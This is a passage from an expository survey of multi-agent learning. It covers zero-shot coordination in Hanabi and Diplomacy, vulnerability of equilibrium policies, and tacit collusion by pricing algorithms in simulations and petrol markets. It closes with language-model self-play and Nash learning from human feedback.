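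In Hanabi, other-play raised SAD's average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. When agents were also trained to predict which cards are playable, other-play raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points even when a team had lost all its lives. The other-play agent did better on 15 of 20 decks and tied on two.

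Other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and it rules out only conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. One other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This rule is the same under any permutation of the colours, so other-play does not prevent it.

Developers who agree to use other-play will still write different code. Wolski and colleagues simulated this in Yokai, another cooperative card game, by training 22 versions with different network designs and settings. They discarded 11 that did poorly in self-play. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This suggests that comparing random seeds is a reasonable substitute for comparing separate implementations, although one research team wrote all the versions and tested only one game.

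### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning does not need a list of symmetries. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the method on a guessing game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light at no penalty, let Bob see the pet for a 5-point penalty, or end the game for a reward of 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points.

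Self-play teams use the light as a code for cat or dog and earn 10. Some teams learn that "on" means cat and others that it means dog, so when agents from different runs are paired, about half of the pairs lose 10.

Off-belief learning avoids this because each agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, usually at random, but expects everyone to play well from then on. In the guessing game, the reasoning goes backwards from Bob's choice:

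1. If Bob sees only the light, he treats it as random and learns nothing from it. A guess would earn 0 on average, so he declines and the team gets 0.5.
2. If Bob sees the pet, he guesses correctly and earns 10.
3. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from showing Bob the pet. She shows him the pet.

In general, let $Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ after observations $\tau$ if everyone has followed $\pi_0$ so far and will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ afterwards. The new policy is

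$$\pi_1(a\mid\tau)\propto \exp\bigl(Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau)/T\bigr),$$

where $T$ sets how random it is. Hu and colleagues proved that this policy is unique for any $T>0$ in games where agents move one at a time. Since $\pi_0$ fixes all beliefs about the past, each decision depends only on later ones, and backward calculation gives every training run the same answer.

Training a best response to a random partner would not work. Alice would expect Bob to guess at random even after he saw the pet, so she would end the game.

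The method can be repeated. A level-2 agent assumes that level-1 agents chose the past actions, so when a partner gives a hint about a card, the agent can infer that the card is probably useful. The table shows average two-player Hanabi scores from the 2021 study, including scores for pairings with an agent that imitates human players.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
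|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-play agents did much worse with the human imitator than with one another. In Hanabi, they consistently learned to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card, and they scored an average of only 4.05 points when paired with an agent trained to use colour hints. Agents trained with the same method can therefore share a convention that other partners do not know.

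The level-1 agents show that agents can be compatible without being at an equilibrium. They ignore what a partner's choice of hint reveals about the cards, so an agent that used this information could score higher. Hu and colleagues proved that if the policy stops changing from one level to the next, it is approximately a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### More randomness during training

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) later achieved higher cross-play scores with a simpler change. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, they trained agents with ordinary PPO but increased its entropy bonus. After training, the agents always took their most probable action, which can recover points otherwise lost to randomness.

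The two-button game shows why this makes separate runs compatible. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two agents' probabilities of pressing A, and $\alpha$ the weight of the entropy bonus. Learning can stop only where

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{2y-1}{\alpha},\qquad \ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\frac{2x-1}{\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, these equations have three solutions: both agents mostly press A, both mostly press B, or both press each button half the time. If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, only the third remains, so every run ends there. Forkel and colleagues proved that every finite cooperative game has such a threshold when the policy is a table and learning follows the exact gradient. Above the threshold, all runs converge to the same policy, which treats symmetric options alike.

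In the two-button game this policy earns only 1/2, no more than the separate teams earned in cross-play. Other-play and off-belief learning from a random $\pi_0$ can't do better either, because the rules give no reason to prefer one button over the other.

Hanabi gives agents more to coordinate on. With an entropy weight of 0.01, two-player teams averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. Raising the weight to 0.05 left the self-play average nearly unchanged at 24.48 but raised the cross-play average to 24.45, and a different network design raised cross-play to 24.46. The previous record was 24.30. In four-player games, the same increase in entropy weight raised cross-play from 0.31 to 24.10.

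The method fails when cooperation requires a reliable partner. In a version of the guessing game where showing the pet reduces the reward by 8, showing it would still earn 2 if Bob then guessed correctly. But enough randomness to prevent arbitrary codes also makes Bob's guesses unreliable, so Alice learns to end the game for a reward of 1. In Yokai, agents became compatible only with so much randomness that they could no longer learn to play well.

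### Conventions that people already use

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested whether agents that score high in cross-play also score high with human-like partners. As partners, they used the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows written conventions that human players use, and bots trained on human Hanabi games.

They also had language models write programs to play Hanabi. Each model received the rules and was told to write a program that would cooperate with independently written ones. It had up to two hours to revise the program, using only self-play results. The finished program then played without the language model. In some runs, the model also received a description of the human conventions.

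Finally, they trained neural networks by self-play and penalized them for assigning low probability to the actions one of these programs would choose. The program served as a reference policy that steered training towards particular conventions.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
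| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program, given the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The high-entropy agents were almost perfectly compatible with one another but scored less than half as much with the bots trained on human games. The guided network did best with both kinds of bot and lost little in cross-play. The study had no human players, so it gives less direct evidence of how agents play with people than the 2020 test with club members.

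The written programs also had the best cross-play scores in Yokai and in all six layouts of the cooking game Overcooked V2. In one layout, ordinary self-play teams averaged 194 together and −30 with strangers, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 231 together and 218 with strangers.

Greater ability alone did not make the programs compatible. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximize self-play scores instead, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The models may also have learned similar habits from similar training data, so their programs are not independent in the way that randomly initialized networks are. Memory of the benchmark probably does not fully explain the compatibility, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and the programs were also compatible in two new ones.

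### Diplomacy among people

Diplomacy combines cooperation with competition. Seven players fight for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18. Everyone gives orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's move. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from the moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human games. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders, so one network proposes a short list for each player. A second network estimates the value of the positions those orders lead to. DORA treats the current turn as a one-move game with these values as payoffs and calculates an approximate equilibrium. It also tries small changes to the listed orders and adds any that do better against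 that equilibrium. Both networks then learn from the result.

DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, its results depended on the other players. A single agent trained on human games did extremely poorly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed against six agents trained on human games. Lack of skill therefore doesn't fully explain DORA's failure. Bakhtin and colleagues interpret the results as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the method isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players.

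*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a successor, Diplodocus, that learns by self-play with a pull towards a reference policy, a network that imitates people. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than any other participant who played more than two games. They ranked first and third on a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength.

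Diplodocus still used unfamiliar strategies despite the pull toward human play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that it played Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly as a naval one. It also often gave up areas people would consider vital in order to take others that were easier to defend.

### When an equilibrium policy is safe among strangers

An equilibrium policy's guarantee against strangers holds only in two-player zero-sum games, and Diplomacy, though zero-sum, has more than two players. With two players, an opponent that leaves the equilibrium cannot gain, so the other player does no worse than at equilibrium. With three, two players can change their policies and both gain at the third's expense.

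MacQueen and Wright show this with a game between a defender and two raiders. The defender either relaxes or defends, and each raider attacks either the defender or the other raider. A raider that attacks a relaxed defender takes 1 from it. If one raider attacks the defender and the second attacks the first, the second takes 1 from the first. If the raiders attack each other, both get 0. The defender always gets 0 when it defends.

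In one equilibrium, the defender relaxes while the raiders attack each other. If one raider turns on the defender, it wins 1 from the defender and loses 1 to the other raider, so its payoff doesn't change. If both raiders turn on the defender, each gains 1 and the defender loses 2. So self-play can teach the defender to relax, which would fail against raiders from another training run.

No-regret learners may also lose coordination they had during training. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents' shared history can link their choices. Strangers lack that history, so the same individual policies may no longer form an equilibrium.

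MacQueen and Wright measure the possible loss as vulnerability, the difference between a policy's payoff with its training partners and its payoff with the worst possible strangers:

$$\mathrm{Vul}_i(s)=u_i(s)-\min_{s'_{-i}}u_i(s_i,s'_{-i}).$$

They proved that vulnerability is low if the game nearly decomposes into separate two-player games. Two conditions must hold:

- Each player's payoff is within $\delta$ of a sum of payoffs from constant-sum games with each of the other players. A constant-sum game is like a zero-sum game, except that the two payoffs may add up to a number other than zero.
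- Near-equilibria of this approximating game are also near-equilibria of every two-player game in it, so no player could gain more than $\gamma$ in any of them by deviating.

With $n$ players, the vulnerability of a policy learned by no-regret self-play is then at most

$$(n-1)\gamma+2\delta.$$

In a sum of two-player games, each stranger causes a separate loss. The second condition limits each of these $n-1$ losses to $\gamma$, and $2\delta$ covers the error in approximating the original payoffs.

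The raider game decomposes exactly, so $\delta=0$. But each raider could gain 1 by attacking the relaxed defender if their two-player game stood alone, so $\gamma=1$. The bound is therefore 2, which is exactly how much the defender can lose. In the two-button game, the agents' payoffs add up to 2 when they match and 0 when they do not, so no constant-sum game can approximate it with $\delta$ below 1/2. The bound is therefore at least 1, and an agent's payoff can fall by that much, from 1 to 0.

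A version of the theorem applies when the strangers have also learned by self-play. Its conditions need to hold only for the policies that self-play can produce. MacQueen and Wright tested it on three-player Leduc poker by training 900 sets of policies with CFR+ in 30 groups. On average, $\delta$ was 0.009 and $\gamma$ was 0.004, which gives a bound of 0.026. The bound was about 2.5 times the largest loss they measured within each group. In a tiny version of Hanabi, separate runs learned opposite codes, and the loss was about 1, where the bound was also 1.

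The poker policies within each group were fairly similar, which may partly explain why they lost so little against one another. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that skilled players in multiplayer Texas hold'em also stay in a part of the game that nearly decomposes. This would explain why self-play programs have beaten professionals at the game without a theoretical guarantee, but the game is too large to check the conjecture directly.

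## Pricing algorithms in simulation and in real markets

Two sellers in the same market face a problem like the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep their prices high, but either can gain for a while by undercutting the other. To test directly whether a learned policy responds to deviations, researchers can train two simulated sellers together, force one to cut its price for a single period, and record the other's response. If a threat keeps prices high, the rival should carry it out in this off-path situation.

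### Two sellers that learn high prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran this test on pairs of Q-learning sellers. In each period, both sellers choose one of 15 prices at the same time. A unit costs 1 to supply, and at prices $p_1$ and $p_2$ seller $i$ sells

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}.$$

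The cheaper seller gets more customers but not all of them, and the 1 in the denominator represents people who buy from neither. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, both sellers charge about 1.473 and earn 0.223 per period. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.925 and earn 0.337 on each. Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by where the average profit $\bar\pi$ falls between the Nash profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

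$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}.$$

Each seller sees both prices from the previous period, which gives 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 estimates. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$, earning $\pi$ and reaching situation $s'$, it updates a single entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Bigr].$$

In the main experiment, the learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.15 and the discount factor $\delta$ was 0.95. The sellers chose prices at random at first and gradually did so less often, reaching about 2 per cent of the time after a million periods.

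The profit index averaged 0.85 over 1,000 pairs, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 when Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate and how quickly exploration faded. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. At mid-range settings, policies needed an average of 850,000 periods to stabilize, which would take years if each period lasted a few minutes.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to make the price cut that was most profitable in the short run. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and the price war usually ended after five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the first seller lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut. When the forced cut was small, both sellers then charged even less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment would explain this overshooting, but a mechanical return to the earlier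 prices would not.

They also found that profits were only modestly above the Nash level when sellers could not remember past prices. When sellers remembered prices but cared little about future profit, with a discount factor of 0.35, the index was 0.16. High prices in this market therefore depend on memory and patience. This is consistent with sellers punishing deviations but doesn't prove that they do, because they may use their memory in other ways.

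### High prices without punishment

Sellers may also charge high prices because they have not discovered that undercutting pays. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reviews several examples. Abada and Lambin found that algorithms without enough memory to make threats reached high prices when they explored too little. Hansen, Misra and Pai studied two identical deterministic algorithms that tried the same prices at the same time, so neither learned what it would earn as the cheaper seller.

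Random exploration does not always solve this problem. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, showed that two Q-learners can cooperate for long periods even if they have no memory and explore independently. They call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. It works as follows in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

1. While both agents cooperate, each estimates the value of cooperation at about 3. Occasional experiments with defection earn 5, so the estimate for defection rises until one agent switches to it.
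2. The partner now earns 0 by cooperating and soon switches too. Both earn 1, so their estimates for defection fall.
3. They rarely try cooperation during this phase, so its estimate still largely reflects the time when both cooperated. Once the estimate for defection drops below it, both agents return to cooperation.

Suppose the estimates are 4 for defection and 3 for cooperation when mutual defection begins, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agents ignore future rewards. After four rounds of mutual defection, the estimate for defection is 2.97. An agent that tries the other action one time in 20 has an 81 per cent chance of not having tried cooperation in those rounds, in which case its estimate for cooperation is still 3.

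The cycle depends on each agent updating its estimate only for the action it has just taken. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that the effect disappears if an algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. A seller could do this if it could calculate what its other prices would have earned. More exploration can also prevent such collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) adds the timing of updates to the conditions that matter.

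In both of these explanations, sellers fail to learn which price would earn them the most. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that high prices can arise without this failure and without any explicit threat. In their main model, two sellers with no costs post prices between 0 and 1, and a single buyer buys from the cheaper one. The one-shot Nash price is close to zero. Seller 1 uses a no-regret learning rule. Seller 2 draws its price from a fixed distribution, regardless of what seller 1 does.

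For example, let seller 2's price exceed $p$ with probability $c/p$ for every $p$ from $c$ up to 1, which leaves a probability of $c$ that it charges exactly 1. Seller 1 then earns $p\cdot c/p=c$ at any price $p$ in this range, and a slight change to the distribution makes a price just below 1 its best choice. Seller 1 then makes the sale only when seller 2 charges 1, and earns $c$ on average. Seller 2 makes the sale the rest of the time and earns

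$$\int_c^1 p\cdot\frac{c}{p^2}\,dp=c\ln\frac1c .$$

If $c=1/e$, each seller earns about 0.37 on average, and the buyer pays 0.74 of the monopoly price. In any single round, seller 2 could earn more by pricing just below seller 1. But if it kept doing so, seller 1's learning rule would lower seller 1's price too. This reaction deters undercutting even though nobody designed it as a threat.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that a pair of pricing algorithms that keeps prices above the competitive level can be a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, if one seller's algorithm has no swap regret. The other seller must use a different kind of algorithm, because prices converge to the competitive level when both use multiplicative weights or a similar no-regret rule.

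### Does deviating pay?

If researchers force one seller to cut its price and a price war follows, that is weak evidence of punishment when a seller could still gain by deviating in another way. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), which tests language-model agents, therefore requires evidence both that the rival responds and that the deviation is unprofitable. The result may depend on which deviations researchers try.

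In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, then froze their policies. The average price was about 1.775, two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Profits change little near the monopoly price, so two sellers that both charge 1.775 have a profit index of 0.87, close to the 0.85 in Calvano and colleagues' study.

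| Test on the frozen pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for one period | The rival cut its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs |
| Calculate whether that cut paid | It did not pay in 946 pairs |
| Force one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival cut its price in 960 pairs |
| Calculate the best possible deviation against the rival's policy | It raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average |

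The first two results replicate the original findings, and the third replicates earlier work by Epivent and Lambin. Repeated-game theory allows a policy to punish any departure from the agreed path, so a seller can start a price war even when its rival has raised its price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that in 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same long-run prices or price cycle, so prices would recover from any disturbance. This alone does not rule out punishment either. Two Pavlov players also return to cooperation from every situation, yet Pavlov can be an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

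The result for the best deviation is much stronger evidence. The rival's policy is frozen and its response to each of the 225 situations is known, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the best plan against it exactly. In all but one of the pairs, at least one seller could gain by deviating. When both sellers charge 1.775, each earns about 0.322 per period, so a gain of 17.5 per cent would raise a seller's profit to about 0.378. That is more than its share of the monopoly profit, so the deviator must be undercutting a rival that keeps its price high or repeatedly raises it again.

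Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium on the path of play, and that suboptimal choices caused an average loss of only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two results are compatible. As they read it, the earlier calculation changes one price at a time and assumes that the seller then returns to its learned policy, whereas a longer plan can also change what the seller does during the price war. The two groups also trained their sellers differently. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their policies were stable, as in the original study, the average gain from the best deviation was 10.4 per cent. This suggests that longer training reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it, although five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

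Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched the sellers with a grim-trigger rival, which started at a cooperative price and switched permanently to the Nash price if a seller undercut it. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the 2,048 sellers had undercut it. The size of the tables does not explain this, because the researchers wrote policies of the same size by hand that punished undercutting either temporarily or permanently.

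The learned policies thus deter a single price cut but not a well-planned series of cuts. The sellers do not find such a series because exploration has almost stopped by the time their rival's policy settles. Most of their earlier experiments were against a rival that was still choosing many prices at random. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, because each seller has stopped trying the deviations whose value it misestimates. KataGo similarly failed to find the ring attack in self-play, but in the pricing case the undiscovered deviation would lower the price for customers.

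Other training methods and markets can lead to different policies. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learning seller, trained in self-play, that punishes a deviation for exactly one period and then cooperates again. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners always charge the high price, even after a rival deviates, and others under which they behave like grim trigger. Less is known about neural networks. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), they learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learners did, but only in some runs.

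### Meeting a new rival

A seller that had learned a general rule for rewarding high prices and punishing cuts should be able to use it with other sellers. Calvano and colleagues tested this by swapping partners between trained pairs and letting them continue to learn without random exploration. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below 0.85 in less than a tenth of the original training time.

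Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, paired trained pricing algorithms with new partners, without further learning, and found that prices fell to around the one-shot Nash level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated this with 2,000 random pairings. Their index, which measures prices instead of profits, fell on average from 0.67 to 0.13. The drop was just as large when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. These sellers shared a price but, like Hanabi players from separate training runs, had not learned compatible ways of returning to it from other situations.

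Eschenbaum and colleagues got high prices to survive a change of partner, at least in some versions of the market, by letting each seller see only its own last price. They did this to stop sellers from overfitting to a particular rival. The restriction also means that a frozen policy cannot react to a rival's price cut, so punishment cannot explain the high prices.

Collusion may break down less completely if sellers can adapt. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) studied trained sellers that had limited time to adjust to unfamiliar opponents. Sellers that had colluded more beforehand tended to sustain or restore collusion, even after a rival exploited them.

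### One-shot and repeated-game predictions

The one-shot Nash equilibrium is a poor prediction for sellers that have trained together, but a fairly good one for frozen sellers that meet for the first time. Repeated-game theory allows for the high prices of the trained pairs, but it also allows for many others. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and would respond to any cut by charging the Nash price forever. A seller that deviates earns 0.412 instead of 0.337 in the first period, and 0.223 in every later one. Deviating does not pay if

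$$\delta\ge\frac{0.412-0.337}{0.412-0.223}\approx0.4 .$$

At the simulations' discount factor of 0.95, the competitive price, the monopoly price and many prices in between can all be equilibrium outcomes. The theory does not predict that learners will choose a price about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

The theory predicts that collusion becomes harder when sellers care less about the future. This largely holds in the simulations, although profits fall gradually and start falling while the discount factor is still well above the threshold of 0.4. The learned policies fit the theory less well, since they are rarely subgame perfect and most are not even Nash equilibria when tested against the best deviation. They also do not go through the long cycles of drift and collapse seen in simulated populations, because the sellers stop exploring and their off-path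 estimates stop changing.

The details of the simulation also affect the price. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised the number of available prices from 15 to 200 without lengthening training, their price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Calvano and colleagues, who trained their sellers until they were stable, still found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices. Part of the difference may therefore come from how much experience the sellers had in each situation.

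### Petrol stations and other real markets

In real markets, researchers usually cannot see the sellers' software or force a seller to change its price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority. Machine-learning pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public record showed which of them had adopted it.

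*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarizes how the study inferred which stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The researchers looked for sudden breaks in four aspects of each station's pricing: the number of price changes per day, the speed of its responses to competitors, and its reactions to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its largest breaks in at least two of these fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

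The researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an indicator of whether its headquarters supported it, and estimated the effect of adoption from differences between brands. Directly comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a well-managed station might both buy the software and earn higher margins anyway. Using differences between brands removes the influence of individual managers, but not of other changes a brand may have made to its pricing at the same time.

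Adopting the pricing software raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, but stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, in which case they rose by almost 40 per cent. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because if it had helped mainly by predicting demand or costs, it should have helped stations without competitors too.

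In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted pricing algorithms. This delay would fit algorithms that gradually learned to avoid competing. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price increase. The frozen Q-learners, by contrast, cut their prices after both cuts and increases by a rival.

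These results come closer than other field data to the forced-cut test, but they do not establish the mechanism. The researchers identified adopters partly by how quickly they responded, so the method partly explains why adopters reacted faster, though it does not explain the difference between cuts and increases. A real price cut may also follow a fall in costs that affects both stations. A fixed rule that matches every cut would produce the same pattern without any learning. The researchers also could not tell whether competing stations used the same supplier, which could have coordinated their prices.

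The estimates also depend on how adoption is inferred. The 2021 version inferred it from only three signs, classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and estimated an average rise in margins of 9 per cent. For two-station markets where both stations adopted, it estimated a rise of 38 per cent, close to the later figure.

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses direct information on which Swedish petrol stations used which software between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Most algorithms followed fixed rules, and three of the four largest chains bought theirs from outside suppliers. In markets with two stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did. Because so few Swedish stations used AI, these results do not contradict the German finding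 about markets where every station adopts. They show, however, that fast responses to price cuts are common in a market where most of the software does not learn.

Studies of online shops also find pricing effects that do not require algorithms to learn punishment. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Brown and MacKay found that prices rise for all sellers when some have faster pricing technology than others, and Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. People may also cause the coordination themselves. *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes a Brazilian investigation of Aprix, which sells pricing software to petrol stations and used the prisoner's dilemma in a brochure for prospective clients.

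Calvano and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which authorities obtain suspect algorithms and run them in a simulation of the relevant market. The later results imply that such a test should include price increases, unfamiliar rivals and the most profitable deviation as well as a single price cut. An authority may not know enough about demand to calculate profits, so *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) looked for warning signs in the policies alone. In simulated markets, three measures of how policies move from one pair of prices to the next had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with the profit index.

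## Language models trained or run against one another

A language model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible reply based on its context, the text it has received so far. When language models play one another, their behaviour can change in two ways. Training may update the network's weights, as with the Go and poker programs. Or the weights may stay fixed while the context grows, so the model responds to the record of earlier rounds.

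Theorems about learning rules apply at least approximately to the first case, where training updates the model's weights. In the second case, the model is a single fixed policy for the whole repeated game. Tit-for-tat is also fixed in this sense, although its actions depend on what its partner did. We can still ask whether such a policy is a best response, but theorems about where weight updates lead do not apply to it. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), many systems of interacting agents then relied on elaborate prompts, but this was unlikely to last.

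### Self-play that updates the weights

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play on text versions of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, with its role specified in an instruction. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both received 0 for a draw. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and training adjusted the probability of the whole reply, including the reasoning.

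The update was a policy gradient with a separate baseline $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and role $p$. After a game in which that role received reward $R_p$, the baseline and the advantage became

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow\alpha\,b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}.$$

Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 60 per cent of games and loses the rest. If a win earns 1 and a loss −1, the first player's average reward is 0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. Subtracting each role's average as a baseline makes a win count for about 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second, so the model's moves get no credit for the advantage of going first.

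Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent after 400 updates, although training included no benchmark problems. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4 per cent, while imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to only 39.7. Two models that had already received further training improved much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained 1.4. Part of the benefit may therefore come from abilities that other kinds of training also bring out.

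Liu and colleagues used another language model to look for reasoning habits that the trained model carried over from games to mathematics. Late in training, the trained model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of game records and 71 per cent of mathematical solutions. Calculating expected payoffs carried over less: the model did this in 78 per cent of game records and 28 per cent of solutions. In one such calculation, during a game of Kuhn poker, the model held a jack and faced a bet. It worked out that folding would lose one chip and calling would lose two, so it folded.

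Training against a fixed opponent did worse than self-play. Against a random opponent, training collapsed. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the learner's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found strategies that exploited this opponent. The self-play learner won 51 to 52 per cent of games against the version of itself from 16 updates earlier, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the difficulty rose with the learner's ability.

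That steady win rate does not rule out cycling. A learner that circles the equilibrium of matching pennies also does slightly better than its recent versions, because it has just adjusted to them. Results against outside opponents can also be misleading. In Pig Dice, a game absent from its training, the model trained only on negotiation won 98.6 per cent of games against Gemini-2.0-Flash but 1.1 per cent against the models trained on tic-tac-toe and poker.

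Within 100 to 200 updates without the separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its benchmark average fell from 44 to 40 per cent. Subtracting a baseline changes the noise in a policy-gradient update but not its expected direction. A reward for short answers therefore makes the collapse hard to explain, since the expected reward was the same with and without baselines. Noise can apparently change a language model's behaviour substantially when the reward does too little to constrain it.

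### Preferences as a game

Self-play can also train a model to give answers that people like. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) analyses one such method, Nash learning from human feedback. Two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and the winner is the copy whose answer a randomly chosen user prefers. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

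Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer answer B. Always giving A is a strict equilibrium, because a copy that switches to B wins 40 per cent of the time instead of 50. Training for reward therefore eliminates the minority's answer. If users were evenly split, every mixture of A and B would win half the time against every other, and the mixture that training reached would depend on noise or a reference policy.

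Offering users several answers helps only if the answers differ. Cai and Zheng prove that for any number of samples, there are cases in which the equilibrium policy cannot guarantee a win rate more than slightly above one half. They propose a game with $k+1$ copies, in which a copy wins if the user prefers its answer to those of all the others. This rewards answers that the other copies rarely give. If the model draws $k$ answers from a symmetric equilibrium policy of this game, the user prefers at least one of them to any rival's single answer with probability at least $k/(k+1)$, or 80 per cent for four answers. No method can guarantee more in general. Cai and Zheng also give convergence guarantees for self-play in these games.

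### Fixed models in markets and shared workspaces

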